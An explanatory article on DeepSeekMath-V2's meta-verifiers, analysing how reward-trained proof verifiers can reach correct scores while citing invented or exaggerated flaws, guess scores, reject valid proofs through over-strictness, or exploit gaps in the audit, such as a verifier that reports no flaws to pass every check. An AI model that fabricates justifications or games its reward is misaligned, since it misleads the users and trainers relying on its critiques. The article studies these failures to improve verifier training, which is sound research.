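# Meta-verifiers: checking whether the flaws a proof verifier cites are real

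## How a proof verifier is trained to score proofs

A meta-verifier is a language model that checks another model's criticism of a mathematical proof. The other model, called a proof verifier, reads a proof written in ordinary language, writes a critique that lists any flaws, and gives the proof a score. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced meta-verifiers into the training of proof verifiers in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built one and why its first verifier, which had no meta-verifier checking it, was not enough.

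### Why a proof needs a learned judge

Much of the recent progress of language models in mathematics came from reinforcement learning on final answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a rule or another model gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. When the answer to a problem is a number, a program can easily compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with the known one and returning 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Shao and colleagues credit this method with improving language models from poor to near-perfect results in about a year on AIME and HMMT, two American high-school competitions that grade final answers.

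Comparing final answers does not work for proofs. Many problems ask for a derivation and have no final answer to compare. In "prove that there are infinitely many primes", for example, the conclusion is already in the question. Even when there is a final answer, it can be right while the reasoning is wrong. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for all functions f on the real numbers satisfying f(x² − y²) = x·f(x) − y·f(y). A model checks that f(x) = kx works and presents it as the solution. The answer is correct, but the model never shows that no other functions work, which is nearly the whole problem.

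The same group had seven evaluators, all with olympiad medals or doctoral-level training, grade model solutions to 455 problems from the shortlist of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the problems with a definite answer, OpenAI's o3-mini gave the right one 48.3% of the time, but only 14.3% of those right answers came with a fully correct solution. DeepSeek's R1 was right more often (63.2%), but none of its right answers came with a correct solution.

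Those models date from early 2025, and the gap has since narrowed, though unevenly. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains verdicts from 13 expert judges on 5,062 model-written proofs. One part contains only solutions with the right final answer, so the verdicts there measure how often the proof is still wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy when the proof also had to be right, and o3 lost almost 30%. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which compares proof quality across models, still attributes part of Gemini 3 Flash's rating under a looser filter to solutions that reach the right answer without justifying it.

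Proof assistants such as Lean avoid the difficulty because a small core program, which does nothing else, checks each formal proof mechanically. But someone must first write the proof in the assistant's formal language, and in mid-2025 models did this badly. Dekoninck and colleagues tested models on problems from the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many in ordinary language as the best formal prover solved in formal language.

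Human experts can judge ordinary-language proofs, but too slowly for reinforcement learning, which needs a judgement on every attempt a model makes. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) spent more than 500 hours of human labour, including three rounds of review, on labelling the steps of 200 model-written solutions, or over two and a half hours per solution. An ordinary language model is a poor substitute for the experts and needs training to judge proofs, because, according to Shao and colleagues, models that learned mathematics from final-answer rewards often accept wrong proofs, even ones with obvious logical flaws.

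DeepSeek planned to train the verifier and then use its scores as the reward for a second model, the proof generator, so the generator learns to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. Shao and colleagues thought the verifier could learn to score proofs because people can find a gap in a proof without having seen a correct solution. Their verifier therefore works from only the problem, the proof and the scoring rules.

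### The first DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier

Shao and colleagues began by gathering 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics. They prioritized olympiads, the tests countries use to pick their olympiad teams, and problems from after 2010 that explicitly ask for a proof.

Next, the researchers needed proofs, including bad ones. They generated them with a variant of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking, one of the company's general reasoning models. It had no special training in theorem proving and tended to write short proofs with errors, so the researchers prompted it to revise each proof over several rounds for completeness and rigour. The revision probably also made the proofs more useful for training a verifier, since an error that survives several rounds is likely to be harder to spot.

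Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of these proofs, drawn from different kinds of problem such as algebra and number theory. They used three levels:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, with every step clearly justified;
- 0.5 for a proof whose overall logic is sound but which has minor errors or leaves out details;
- 0 for a proof that does not address the problem, or that has a fatal error or a severe gap.

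A proof that relies on a published result cannot score 1 unless it also proves that result. Under these rules, the solution that only tries f(x) = kx would presumably get 0, because it leaves out most of the work.

Each training example consists of a problem, a proof and one number. Shao and colleagues do not report how many proofs the experts scored, or how often two experts agreed. In Dekoninck and colleagues' collection, two judges who graded the same proof as either correct or incorrect agreed 90.4% of the time, which gives some idea of the noise to expect. If the judges err independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. A scale with a middle level leaves more room for disagreement, so some of DeepSeek's labels are surely wrong, and the verifier learns from those too.

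The verifier started as a version of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp already trained on worked reasoning in mathematics and code. Its instructions require it to go through the key steps of the proof and any step that seems doubtful. If a step is correct, the verifier must explain why it seemed doubtful and why it is correct. If a step is wrong, the verifier must explain the error and how it affects the rest of the proof. It gives the score at the end.

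Training uses two rewards. The format reward is 1 if the response contains a fixed phrase that opens the evaluation and, later, a second fixed phrase followed by a boxed score, and 0 otherwise. It checks only wording, so any text between the two phrases passes.

The score reward depends on the distance between the verifier's score s′ and the expert's score s:

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Suppose the expert gave a proof 0 and the verifier gives it 0.5. The score reward is 1 − |0.5 − 0| = 0.5. The total reward is the product of the two, so with the format in order the verifier receives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and with the box missing it receives nothing. These are all the possible values of the score reward:

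| Expert's score | Verifier says 0 | Verifier says 0.5 | Verifier says 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The middle column never falls below 0.5, so 0.5 is a safe guess. If experts would give a proof 0 with probability 40%, 0.5 with probability 25% and 1 with probability 35%, a verifier's expected reward is 0.525 for giving 0, 0.475 for giving 1 and 0.625 for giving 0.5, even though 0.5 is the least likely expert score. The formula therefore pushes a verifier towards 0.5 on proofs it cannot settle, and some small flaw nearly always seems available to justify that score.

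The verifier was trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several responses to the same input, and training makes the ones that earn more than the group's average reward more likely. Over many proofs, critiques that end with the expert's score become more common.

The expert's label is a number for the whole proof, with no list of the proof's flaws. Neither reward compares the flaws in the critique with anything, so a correct score earns full reward even when an invented flaw supports it. (DeepSeek's later verifier multiplies the same two rewards by an audit score, which is the meta-verifier's grade for the critique.)

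Expert labels can include more than a score. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts analyse 888 model-written proofs from beginning to end, mark the steps with repairable errors, mark the first fatal error, and suggest corrections. The experts analysed the whole proof because the earliest error is often trivial and the one that ruins the argument comes later. A trainer can compare a verifier's critique with these findings, but they take experts far more work than a single score, which matters when the training set has to be large.

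### How to measure a verifier's scores

Score accuracy is how closely a verifier's score matches the expert's score for the same proof. Most published comparisons reduce the scores to a verdict of valid or invalid and report two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid proofs the verifier accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid proofs it rejects.

Balanced F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

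Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR / (TPR + TNR)

If a verifier scores 100 proofs, 40 valid and 60 invalid, and accepts 36 of the valid ones, its TPR is 36/40 = 0.9. If it rejects 24 of the invalid ones, its TNR is 24/60 = 0.4. The plain average of the two rates is 0.65, but balanced F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.72/1.3, or about 0.55, because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower rate. A verifier that accepts every proof has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, which gives a plain average of 0.5 but a balanced F1 of 0.

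Lazy acceptance of this kind is common. Pandit and colleagues found that the weaker verifiers in their test marked nearly every step of a solution as correct. When judging single steps, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 56.2% over the rates at which it accepted correct steps and rejected wrong ones, with a balanced F1 of 24.7%. These figures imply rates of about 98% and 14%. If GPT-4.1 behaved like the other weak verifiers, the lower rate is the one for rejecting wrong steps.

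Stronger models lean the same way, though less. Kong and colleagues tested models of 2026 on proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. The figures below, in per cent, count only the verdict and ignore the reasons for it:

| Model | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 |
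| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted nearly all the valid proofs but also most of the invalid ones, so using it to reward a proof generator would reward flawed proofs more often than not. GPT-5.5 was better balanced but harsh. Nearly all its wrong rejections came from excessive strictness, such as objecting to omissions that are conventional in mathematical writing or to harmless choices of notation.

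These rates depend on the set of proofs as well as the model. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which repeated checks by a smaller model had disagreed, so their set is harder than an ordinary sample. On the contest proofs that Dekoninck and colleagues collected, GPT-5, an older model, agreed with the human verdict 90.8% of the time, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other.

Turning a graded score into a verdict of valid or invalid requires a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the results. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) uses a benchmark that marks proofs from 0 to 7 and counts only a 7 as correct. When a 6 also counted, the average of TPR and TNR shifted for most models. On DeepSeek's scale, a sound proof with a missing detail scores 0.5, so it is invalid if only a 1 counts as valid. Kong and colleagues invalidate a proof only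 for a fatal error, so the same proof could well pass under their rule.

A rejection also counts towards TNR whatever the reason, so a verifier can have a high TNR and still point to the wrong step. Shao and colleagues do not publish either rate or the score accuracy for their first verifier. They report only that the accuracy stayed the same after they added the audit score to the reward.

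## Right scores supported by invented flaws

Score accuracy depends only on the number at the end of a critique. Faithfulness is the degree to which the flaws cited in the critique exist in the proof and justify the score. A verifier can give the right score without being faithful, and it can find the real flaw but still give the wrong score. A short proof with a single flaw is enough to show both cases.

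### One proof and four critiques

The problem is to prove that 30 divides n⁵ − n for every integer n. Suppose a proof generator writes this:

1. n⁵ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1)(n² + 1).
2. Of the three consecutive integers n − 1, n and n + 1, one is a multiple of 3 and at least one is even, so 6 divides n⁵ − n.
3. If 5 divides n, then 5 divides n⁵ − n. If 5 does not divide n, then 5 divides n² + 1, so again 5 divides n⁵ − n.
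4. Since 5 and 6 have no common factor, 30 divides n⁵ − n.

The factorisation and the argument for 6 are correct. The claim about n² + 1 is false, since n² + 1 is 17 when n = 4. The theorem still holds there, since 4⁵ − 4 = 1020 = 30 × 34, but the factor of 5 comes from n + 1. A correct argument would consider the remainder when n is divided by 5. If the remainder is 1, then 5 divides n − 1, and if it is 4, then 5 divides n + 1. The number 5 divides n² + 1 only if the remainder is 2 or 3.

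The plan of the proof survives and the repair takes two lines, so assume that the expert gave it 0.5. (A stricter expert might call a false claim fatal and give 0.) Four critiques that a verifier could write would earn these score rewards, which depend only on the distance from the expert's score:

| Flaw the verifier cites | Score it gives | Score reward | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim about n² + 1, with n = 4 as a counterexample | 0.5 | 1 | The flaw exists and justifies the score |
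| An error in the factorisation | 0.5 | 1 | The flaw does not exist |
| The claim about n² + 1, described as fatal | 0 | 0.5 | The flaw exists but does not justify a 0 |
| None | 1 | 0.5 | No invented flaw, but a missed one |

The verifier might wrongly claim that the factorisation expands to n⁵ + n, so the proof starts from a false identity. At n = 2, the product is 1 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 30, which equals 2⁵ − 2, not 2⁵ + 2. This critique still earns the full reward, the same as the critique with the counterexample and twice as much as the one that found the real flaw but judged it too harshly.

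As Shao and colleagues point out, a verifier can support a right score with invented flaws only when the proof is flawed. If the expert gave the proof 1, a verifier that invents a flaw and lowers its score to match loses at least half the reward. If the expert gave 0.5 or 0, the verifier has to cite some flaw, and the reward does not depend on which one.

### The incentive argument

The case for checking critiques rests on four premises:

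- Two well-formed critiques that give a proof the same score earn the same reward.
- On some flawed proofs, the verifier reaches the expert's score while citing an invented flaw.
- When a response beats its group's average, GRPO reinforces every word of it, including any invented flaw.
- No other part of the training penalises an invented flaw.

Training therefore reinforces a critique with invented flaws whenever its score is right and another response in the group receives a lower reward.

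Suppose a verifier writes eight critiques of the proof above. Two cite the false claim and score the proof 0.5, three cite an invented error in the factorisation and also score it 0.5, and three find no error and score it 1. The five critiques that gave 0.5 each earn a reward of 1, and the other three earn 0.5, so the average reward is 0.8125. Training makes all five more likely because their reward is 0.1875 above the average, even though three of them cite the invented error.

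The premises about the reward and GRPO follow from DeepSeek's training setup. The argument also assumes that verifiers often reach the right score with an invented flaw, which is an empirical question. Even if they do, the argument shows only that training doesn't penalize invented flaws and sometimes reinforces them. Invented flaws will become more common than real ones only if they are easier for the verifier to produce, which is likely when the real flaw is hard to spot.

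### Guessing the score instead of finding the flaw

A good objection to all this is that rewarding the score also rewards finding real flaws, just as rewarding final answers has taught models to reason better. The expert's score depends on the real flaws, so finding them is the best way to predict it. A verifier that notices the case n = 4 can see that the rest of the argument stands and has a reason to give 0.5. A verifier that notices nothing has to guess among three scores, and over thousands of proofs it will get less reward.

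A result from Kong and colleagues supports the objection. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a model from Shanghai AI Laboratory, with a reward only for correct verdicts. On 94 proofs kept out of training, its TNR rose from 51.6% to 67.3%. Its TPR fell from 76.1% to 65.5%, so part of the gain came from rejecting proofs more often in general. But the model had also learned something about which proofs are invalid, because balanced F1 still rose from 61.5% to 66.4%.

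A verifier is more likely to support a right score with invented flaws when the score is easy to guess. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares solving mathematics problems with judging which of two responses is better. Invalid reasoning seldom leads to the right answer to a mathematics problem, because the answer can be almost any number or expression. A judge choosing between two responses will be right half the time by guessing. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems with final answers, Wang, Wang and colleagues found that right answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. The contrast is weaker for harder problems, because Mahdavi and colleagues found that most right answers to olympiad problems came with flawed solutions. But a proof verifier that chooses among three scores is still much closer to the judge than to the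 problem-solver.

Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that experts gave 60% of the training proofs 0, 25% of them 0.5 and 15% of them 1. A verifier that ignores the proof and always gives the same score would earn on average:

- always 0: 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.725
- always 0.5: 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.625
- always 1: 0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.275

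A perfect verifier earns 1, so reading the proofs is worth at most 0.275 more than always answering 0.

A real verifier would settle some proofs and guess 0 on others. Suppose it settles half the proofs correctly, answers 0 on the other half, and both halves have the same mix of scores. Its average reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.725 = 0.8625. It gives the expert's score on 80% of the proofs, the 50% it settled and another 30% where 0 happened to be right, so more than a third of its right scores (30 out of 80) are lucky. The verifier has to justify each of those lucky zeros with a fatal error, and since it hasn't found one, it has to invent an error or exaggerate a small one.

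GRPO makes this harder to correct because it compares responses to the same proof. On the 60% of proofs that the experts scored 0, a response that found the fatal error and a response that guessed 0 both earn 1, so training does not favor the one that found the error. Guessing 0 lowers the reward only on the other 40%, and 15 of those 40 percentage points are valid proofs, which have no flaw to find.

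So the objection is right about proofs that the verifier can work out, because a response that finds the flaw at least scores higher than the responses that accept the proof. The objection is much weaker for proofs beyond the verifier's ability, where the verifier can only guess. If that is correct, invented flaws will be most common on the hardest proofs, where readers are also least able to notice them.

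### Right verdicts and wrong reasons on proofs

VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests verifiers, gives some idea of how often this happens. Kong and colleagues collected expert analyses of its 888 model-written proofs. They scored each verifier's rejections once on the verdict alone and once with credit for the reasons, using a grading model to compare those reasons with the expert's findings.

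The table shows the TNR of four models under both methods, in per cent. The last column divides the second figure by the first, which gives roughly the average credit that a correct rejection received for its reasons:

| Model | TNR, verdict only | TNR, with credit for reasons | Average credit per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 73.3 | 55.1 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6 | 55.8 | 0.79 |
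| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0 | 39.1 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9 | 35.0 | 0.92 |

The eleven models tested dropped by an average of 12.3 points, and those that rejected the most invalid proofs dropped the most. When Claude Opus 4.8 rejected an invalid proof, its reasons usually matched the expert's. A verifier that rejects readily will reject some invalid proofs for reasons that no expert gave, as expected from the guessing argument.

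The drop understates how often the reasons were wrong, because a correct rejection scores 0.5 even when its reasons match the expert's poorly. It scores 0.75 if it matches the main error with some omissions or minor false claims, and 1 if the match is complete. GPT-5.5's average of 0.75 could therefore mean that nearly all its correct rejections were good but incomplete, or that as many as about half were poor matches and the rest were complete. If the experts had marked the proof about n⁵ − n as invalid, a rejection that objects to the factorisation would be a poor match but would still score 0.5.

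The drop also includes failings other than invented flaws. One VerifierBench proof argues that, among closed curves enclosing a fixed area, the circle has the shortest perimeter. Its fatal error is in step 9, where it treats the only candidate for a minimum as the minimum without showing that a minimum exists. Step 5 has a harmless slip in a sign convention. A verifier that rejects the proof because of the sign slip has cited a real flaw but missed the fatal one. A verifier also loses credit for citing the right kind of error in the wrong step. Kong and colleagues do not report how much of the 12.3 points comes from invented flaws, so the figure is best read as the combined effect of all unfaithful or incomplete critiques.

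Their analysis of wrong rejections is more relevant to invented flaws, because any fatal flaw cited in a valid proof must be invented or exaggerated. Over-strictness accounts for 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 wrong rejections. In a typical case, the verifier rejects a valid argument about stability because the proof uses a standard linear approximation without writing out the routine derivation. The critique describes the proof accurately, but the omission does not justify a rejection, so the critique fails the second half of the definition of faithfulness.

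The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B wrongly rejected only 17 proofs, 12 of them through over-strictness. In the other five, it invented a flaw by mistaking something the proof was entitled to do for an error. For example, it might reject a proof for building the Borel sets, a standard collection of subsets of the real line, from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same collection.

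On valid proofs, at least, GPT-5.5 mostly exaggerates real issues. The analysis had no separate category for invented errors, but they would presumably have fallen under "other", which has one case. Invention may be more likely on invalid proofs, where a verifier can detect that something is wrong without being able to locate it.

The errors that GPT-5.5 missed suggest that this situation is common. It accepted 112 invalid proofs, and the missed error was an unjustified leap in 51 of them and a false mathematical statement in only five. The false claim about n² + 1 is therefore unusually easy to catch, because a verifier can refute it by trying a few values of n but can't find a missing justification that way.

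### Judges that are right for the wrong reasons

Kong and colleagues show what verifiers do after training, but not whether training on verdicts alone makes their reasons worse. The closest evidence comes from generative reward models, which read a question and two candidate responses, write a critique and name the better response. Developers use them to train assistants on tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result. Like DeepSeek's first verifier, most are trained on the verdict alone, but their verdicts have two possible outcomes instead of three.

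Wang and colleagues tested such judges on HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences with the reviewers' written reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed critique in 26.10% of its correct verdicts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33.62%, and a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, a specialised judge, in 44.24%. In one example, two responses explain the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both factually correct and prefers the better-structured one. The human reviewer preferred the same response, but because the other one contained historical errors. The judge missed a flaw here instead of inventing one, but a reward based only on the verdict would be the same in both cases.

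Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured the share of judges' right verdicts that rested on reasons disagreeing with a reference explanation, before and after training the judges on verdicts alone. For Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, that share rose from 40.0% to 46.9% on HelpSteer3, while accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. On the other two test sets, the share rose from 20.1% to 29.0% and from 36.9% to 45.7%, and accuracy again rose slightly. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, the share changed by no more than about two points on any set, rising on two and falling on one.

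This is the most direct support for the stronger version of the incentive argument, in which training on verdicts makes the reasons worse. But it comes from only one of two model sizes, and from a task that is partly a matter of taste. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, using human reviews for HelpSteer3, and also decided whether a judge's reasons agreed with them. It could therefore mark a sensible reason wrong for differing from the reference. Such disagreements should be rarer in mathematics, where a cited flaw either exists or does not.

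In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a judge built on Google's Gemma3-12B an extra reward for covering the points that a good critique should make. With this reward, 17.14% of the judge's right verdicts still rested on unreliable critiques, compared with 25.81% when they removed it and kept the rest of the method.

OpenAI had already run into invented flaws in 2024, with a training method that did judge the critiques themselves. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and rated critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict the ratings, and its predictions became CriticGPT's reward. OpenAI told the contractors to favour accurate critiques, so an invented bug could lower that reward.

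CriticGPT found more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more real problems and contained more invented bugs and nitpicks. They could adjust this trade-off by choosing among sampled critiques of different lengths, but they did not eliminate it. Contractors who worked from the model's critiques often deleted some of its comments, and they caught about as many bugs as the model alone while reporting fewer invented ones.

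The study weakens any claim that a verdict-only reward is the sole cause of invented flaws. Models also invent flaws when the reward depends on human ratings of the critique, partly because, as McAleese and colleagues noted, raters may struggle to check an obscure claim. A reward based only on the score doesn't include even this imperfect check.

### What a false critique does to the proof generator

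An invented flaw's effect depends on how the proof generator uses the verifier's output. If the generator receives only the score, as its training reward, a false critique with the right score does no harm on that proof. It can do harm later if the verifier bases its scores on superficial features of the text, because such a verifier may agree with experts on the proofs it has seen but score wrongly once the generator's proofs change.

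Lai and colleagues compared two judges whose accuracy differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on wrong reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. They then used each judge to train a copy of the same smaller model, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on separate tests of general, scientific, coding and instruction-following ability, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. The judges also differ in size and training, so this comparison cannot show that the wrong reasons caused the decline, but it does show that a judge's accuracy on existing examples can be a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward.

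The generator can also use the critique itself to revise the proof, and then an invented flaw does immediate harm. Suppose it receives the critique that attacks the factorisation of n⁵ − n. If it follows the critique, it replaces a correct identity with a wrong one. If it doesn't, it may add a lengthy defence of the factorisation. Either way, nothing directs it to the claim about n² + 1, so the real flaw probably stays. The critique with the counterexample n = 4 instead directs it to the line that needs the argument from remainders.

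Shao and colleagues used critiques in this way for the hardest competition problems. Their search starts with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 critiques of each proof. In every round, it keeps the 64 proofs with the highest average scores, pairs each with eight of its critiques, and has the model write a revised proof for each of the 512 pairs. The search picks the eight critiques at random but gives priority to those that report a flaw. This makes sense if the flaws are real. But if a proof is correct and four of its 64 critiques cite invented flaws, those four take priority over the 60 that report no flaw.

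The search runs for up to 16 rounds and stops early only when a proof passes all 64 checks. A small rate of invented flaws can therefore keep a correct proof from passing. If each check has an independent 1% chance of finding fault with the proof, it passes all 64 with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. At 5%, the probability is under 4%. Checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so some correct proofs would pass easily, while others would hardly ever pass because they contain an unusual but valid step that the model tends to misread. DeepSeek ran this search with its final model, whose training already included the meta-verifier.

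Two experiments on judges outside proof verification suggest that better critiques lead to better revisions. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro revise responses with instructions to change only what the critiques called for. On MATH-500, 67.01% of the revised answers were right when the critiques came from a judge trained on verdicts alone, and 68.40% were right when they came from a judge also rewarded for agreeing with human critiques. On HumanEval+, a set of programming tasks, the figures were 82.32% and 87.20%. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with two other models as editors and also got larger improvements from the judge whose training had rewarded the quality of its critiques. The gain on mathematics is small, and neither experiment separates invented flaws from missed ones. That distinction matters because an invented flaw can lead the editor to break a correct step, while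 a missed one leaves the editor no worse off.

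## What the meta-verifier checks and what it ignores

DeepSeek's meta-verifier follows a fixed set of instructions, which Shao and colleagues print in an appendix. It receives the problem, the proof, the critique and the scoring rules that the verifier had to follow. It then writes an analysis of the critique and gives an audit score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It has to judge only whether the critique is reasonable, without solving the problem or establishing whether the proof is right. The audit is reference-free, meaning that the meta-verifier has no expert analysis to compare the critique with.

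### The four checks

Shao and colleagues write of "three aspects" of a critique but list four:

- whether the proof does what the critique describes it as doing;
- whether each cited flaw exists, and whether the critique analyses it correctly;
- whether the critique's wording is accurate;
- whether the score fits the flaws that the critique found, under the scoring rules.

They call the check on flaws the most important. The critique that attacks the factorisation of n⁵ − n passes the first check, since the proof contains that factorisation, but fails the second, because the factorisation is correct. A critique that faults the proof for assuming n is positive would fail both checks, because no line of the proof assumes that.

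A critique can also cite a real flaw but analyse it wrongly. Suppose it correctly objects that 5 does not always divide n² + 1 but gives n = 3 as the counterexample, where 3² + 1 = 10 is divisible by 5. Under the instructions, one judgement covers both whether the flaw exists and whether its analysis is accurate, so this flaw would presumably count as unreasonable, just like an invented one. That seems strict, but a proof generator that tries n = 3 and finds that the claim holds there has little reason to revise the line.

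The meta-verifier must ignore the verifier's explanations of why a step is correct, whether or not they are right. For example, a critique could defend the claim about n² + 1 by arguing that n² always leaves remainder 4 when divided by 5, unless 5 divides n. This is false for n = 1, but the error would not lower the audit score.

### From flaws to an audit score

The meta-verifier first checks whether the flaws cited in the critique are reasonable. If all of them are unreasonable, the audit score is 0. If only some are unreasonable, it is 0.5. The meta-verifier checks the critique's wording and score only if every cited flaw is reasonable or the critique cites none. The audit score is then 0.5 if either contains a mistake and 1 otherwise.

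These are the audit scores for five critiques of the n⁵ − n proof, again assuming that the false claim about n² + 1 is a minor error worth 0.5:

| Flaws the verifier cites | Score it gives | Audit score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim about n² + 1, with n = 4 as a counterexample | 0.5 | 1 | The flaw exists and fits the score |
| An error in the factorisation | 0.5 | 0 | The only cited flaw does not exist |
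| Both of these | 0.5 | 0.5 | One flaw exists and the other does not |
| None | 1 | 1 | There is no cited flaw to reject, and a 1 fits |
| The claim about n² + 1, described as fatal | 0 | 0.5 | The flaw exists but the score is too harsh |

The last row is debatable. If the meta-verifier accepts the flaw and objects only to the score, the result is 0.5. But the word "fatal" is also part of the critique's analysis of the flaw, so a meta-verifier that finds the analysis inaccurate could reject the only cited flaw and give 0. One that agrees with a stricter expert could give 1, because the scoring rules reserve a proof score of 0 for "fatal errors" and do not define them.

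A critique that cites one real flaw and nine invented ones gets an audit score of 0.5. So does a critique that cites nine real flaws and one invented one, or a critique whose only fault is a careless phrase. A verifier that cites only invented flaws can therefore raise its score from 0 to 0.5 by adding any real flaw, however small.

A critique that finds no errors but still gives the proof 0 also gets 0.5, because its score does not match its findings. A verifier that guesses 0 without explanation therefore scores higher in the audit than one that invents an error to support the same guess.

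### Missed flaws

The fourth row of the table follows from an explicit rule. If a critique finds no errors, the meta-verifier must treat it as reasonable "even if there are obvious errors" in the proof. The critique that overlooks the false claim about n² + 1 therefore gets the same audit score as the one that refutes it.

The audit measures something close to precision, the share of reported flaws that are real. It does not measure recall, the share of real flaws that the critique reports, because the meta-verifier would have to search the proof itself for missed flaws, which is the verifier's job.

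The audit doesn't check whether the verifier missed any flaws, so a verifier that answers "no flaws" and gives a score of 1 to every proof gets a perfect audit score each time, even on proofs with fatal errors. During training, only the score reward penalizes this behavior. On the illustrative mix of proofs used earlier, most of which deserved a 0, this verifier's average score reward is 0.275.

That safeguard depends on the mix of sound and flawed proofs. If experts gave 80% of the proofs 1, 15% of them 0.5 and 5% of them 0, the silent verifier would average 0.80 + 0.075 = 0.875. As the proof generator improves, the mix shifts in this direction, so the training set must keep including enough flawed proofs to hold the silent verifier's average down.

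A critique that reports only some of a proof's flaws is harder to catch. If a critique of the VerifierBench proof about the circle cites only the harmless sign slip, misses the fatal gap and scores the proof 0.5, it passes every check, because the meta-verifier compares the score only with the flaws the critique found. The score reward does fall to 0.5 if the expert gave the proof a 0. But if a proof has two minor errors and the critique finds one of them, the expert and the verifier both give it 0.5, and the cited flaw is real. The critique then earns full marks from both the score reward and the meta-verifier, so training doesn't penalise the missed error.

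An audit can check for flaws that a critique missed if it has an expert's analysis to compare against, as in VerifierBench's reference-based audit. Kong and colleagues chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the grading model. It also checks how many of the errors the expert found are covered by the critique, so a critique that reports no flaws in an invalid proof fails immediately.

Without an expert score, the remaining way to catch missed flaws is to verify the proof repeatedly. A verifier that finds a particular flaw in 30% of its attempts has about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) of missing it in all eight independent attempts. Kong and colleagues rely on this when they grade proofs with their trained verifier, which checks each proof eight times and passes it only if all eight critiques accept it.

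Repeated checks do not catch a flaw that the verifier always misses. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for research in economic theory, notes that its own verifier's failure to refute a claim does not certify the claim, and that a flawed lemma accepted by both the proposer and the verifier would go undetected.

### How an audit differs from similar methods

Several other methods also use a language model to check a verifier, but they differ from an audit in what the second model reads, what it produces, and which mistakes it can catch.

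A second verification starts again from the problem and the proof, without the first critique, and scores the proof again. Suppose the first verifier scored the n⁵ − n proof 0.5 because of the invented factorisation error, and a second verifier also gives 0.5 after finding the false claim about n² + 1. The matching scores make the first critique look sound, but an audit would give it 0 because the error it cites doesn't exist. If the first verifier had instead found no flaws, the second would reveal the missed flaw, while an audit would give the critique 1 because it cites no flaws to check. Each method can catch an error that the other misses, which is a reason to use both.

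Voting extends second verification to many critiques of the same solution. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make training data for process reward models, which judge a solution step by step. Its verifier, Qwen3-32B, writes 16 verifications of a solution, each of which marks every step as correct or incorrect and ends with a verdict on the whole. One version of the method takes the majority verdict and randomly picks a verification that agrees with it. The other takes the majority label for each step and picks a verification that matches on every step.

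Suppose all 16 verifications reject the n⁵ − n proof, ten because of the claim about n² + 1 and six because of the invented factorisation error, and each marks only that one step as wrong. A vote on the verdict is unanimous, so a verification picked at random from the majority cites the invented flaw 37.5% of the time. A vote on each step always selects one of the ten good verifications, but it would always select a bad one if the numbers were reversed. An audit checks each critique against the proof, so its result doesn't depend on how many other critiques cite the same flaw.

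When DeepSeek labels new proofs automatically, its verifier writes several critiques of each proof, and the meta-verifier runs several audits on each critique that reports a flaw. A critique counts as valid if most of its audits confirm it. Critiques that report no flaw aren't audited, which makes sense because the meta-verifier doesn't penalize missed flaws and would pass nearly all such critiques.

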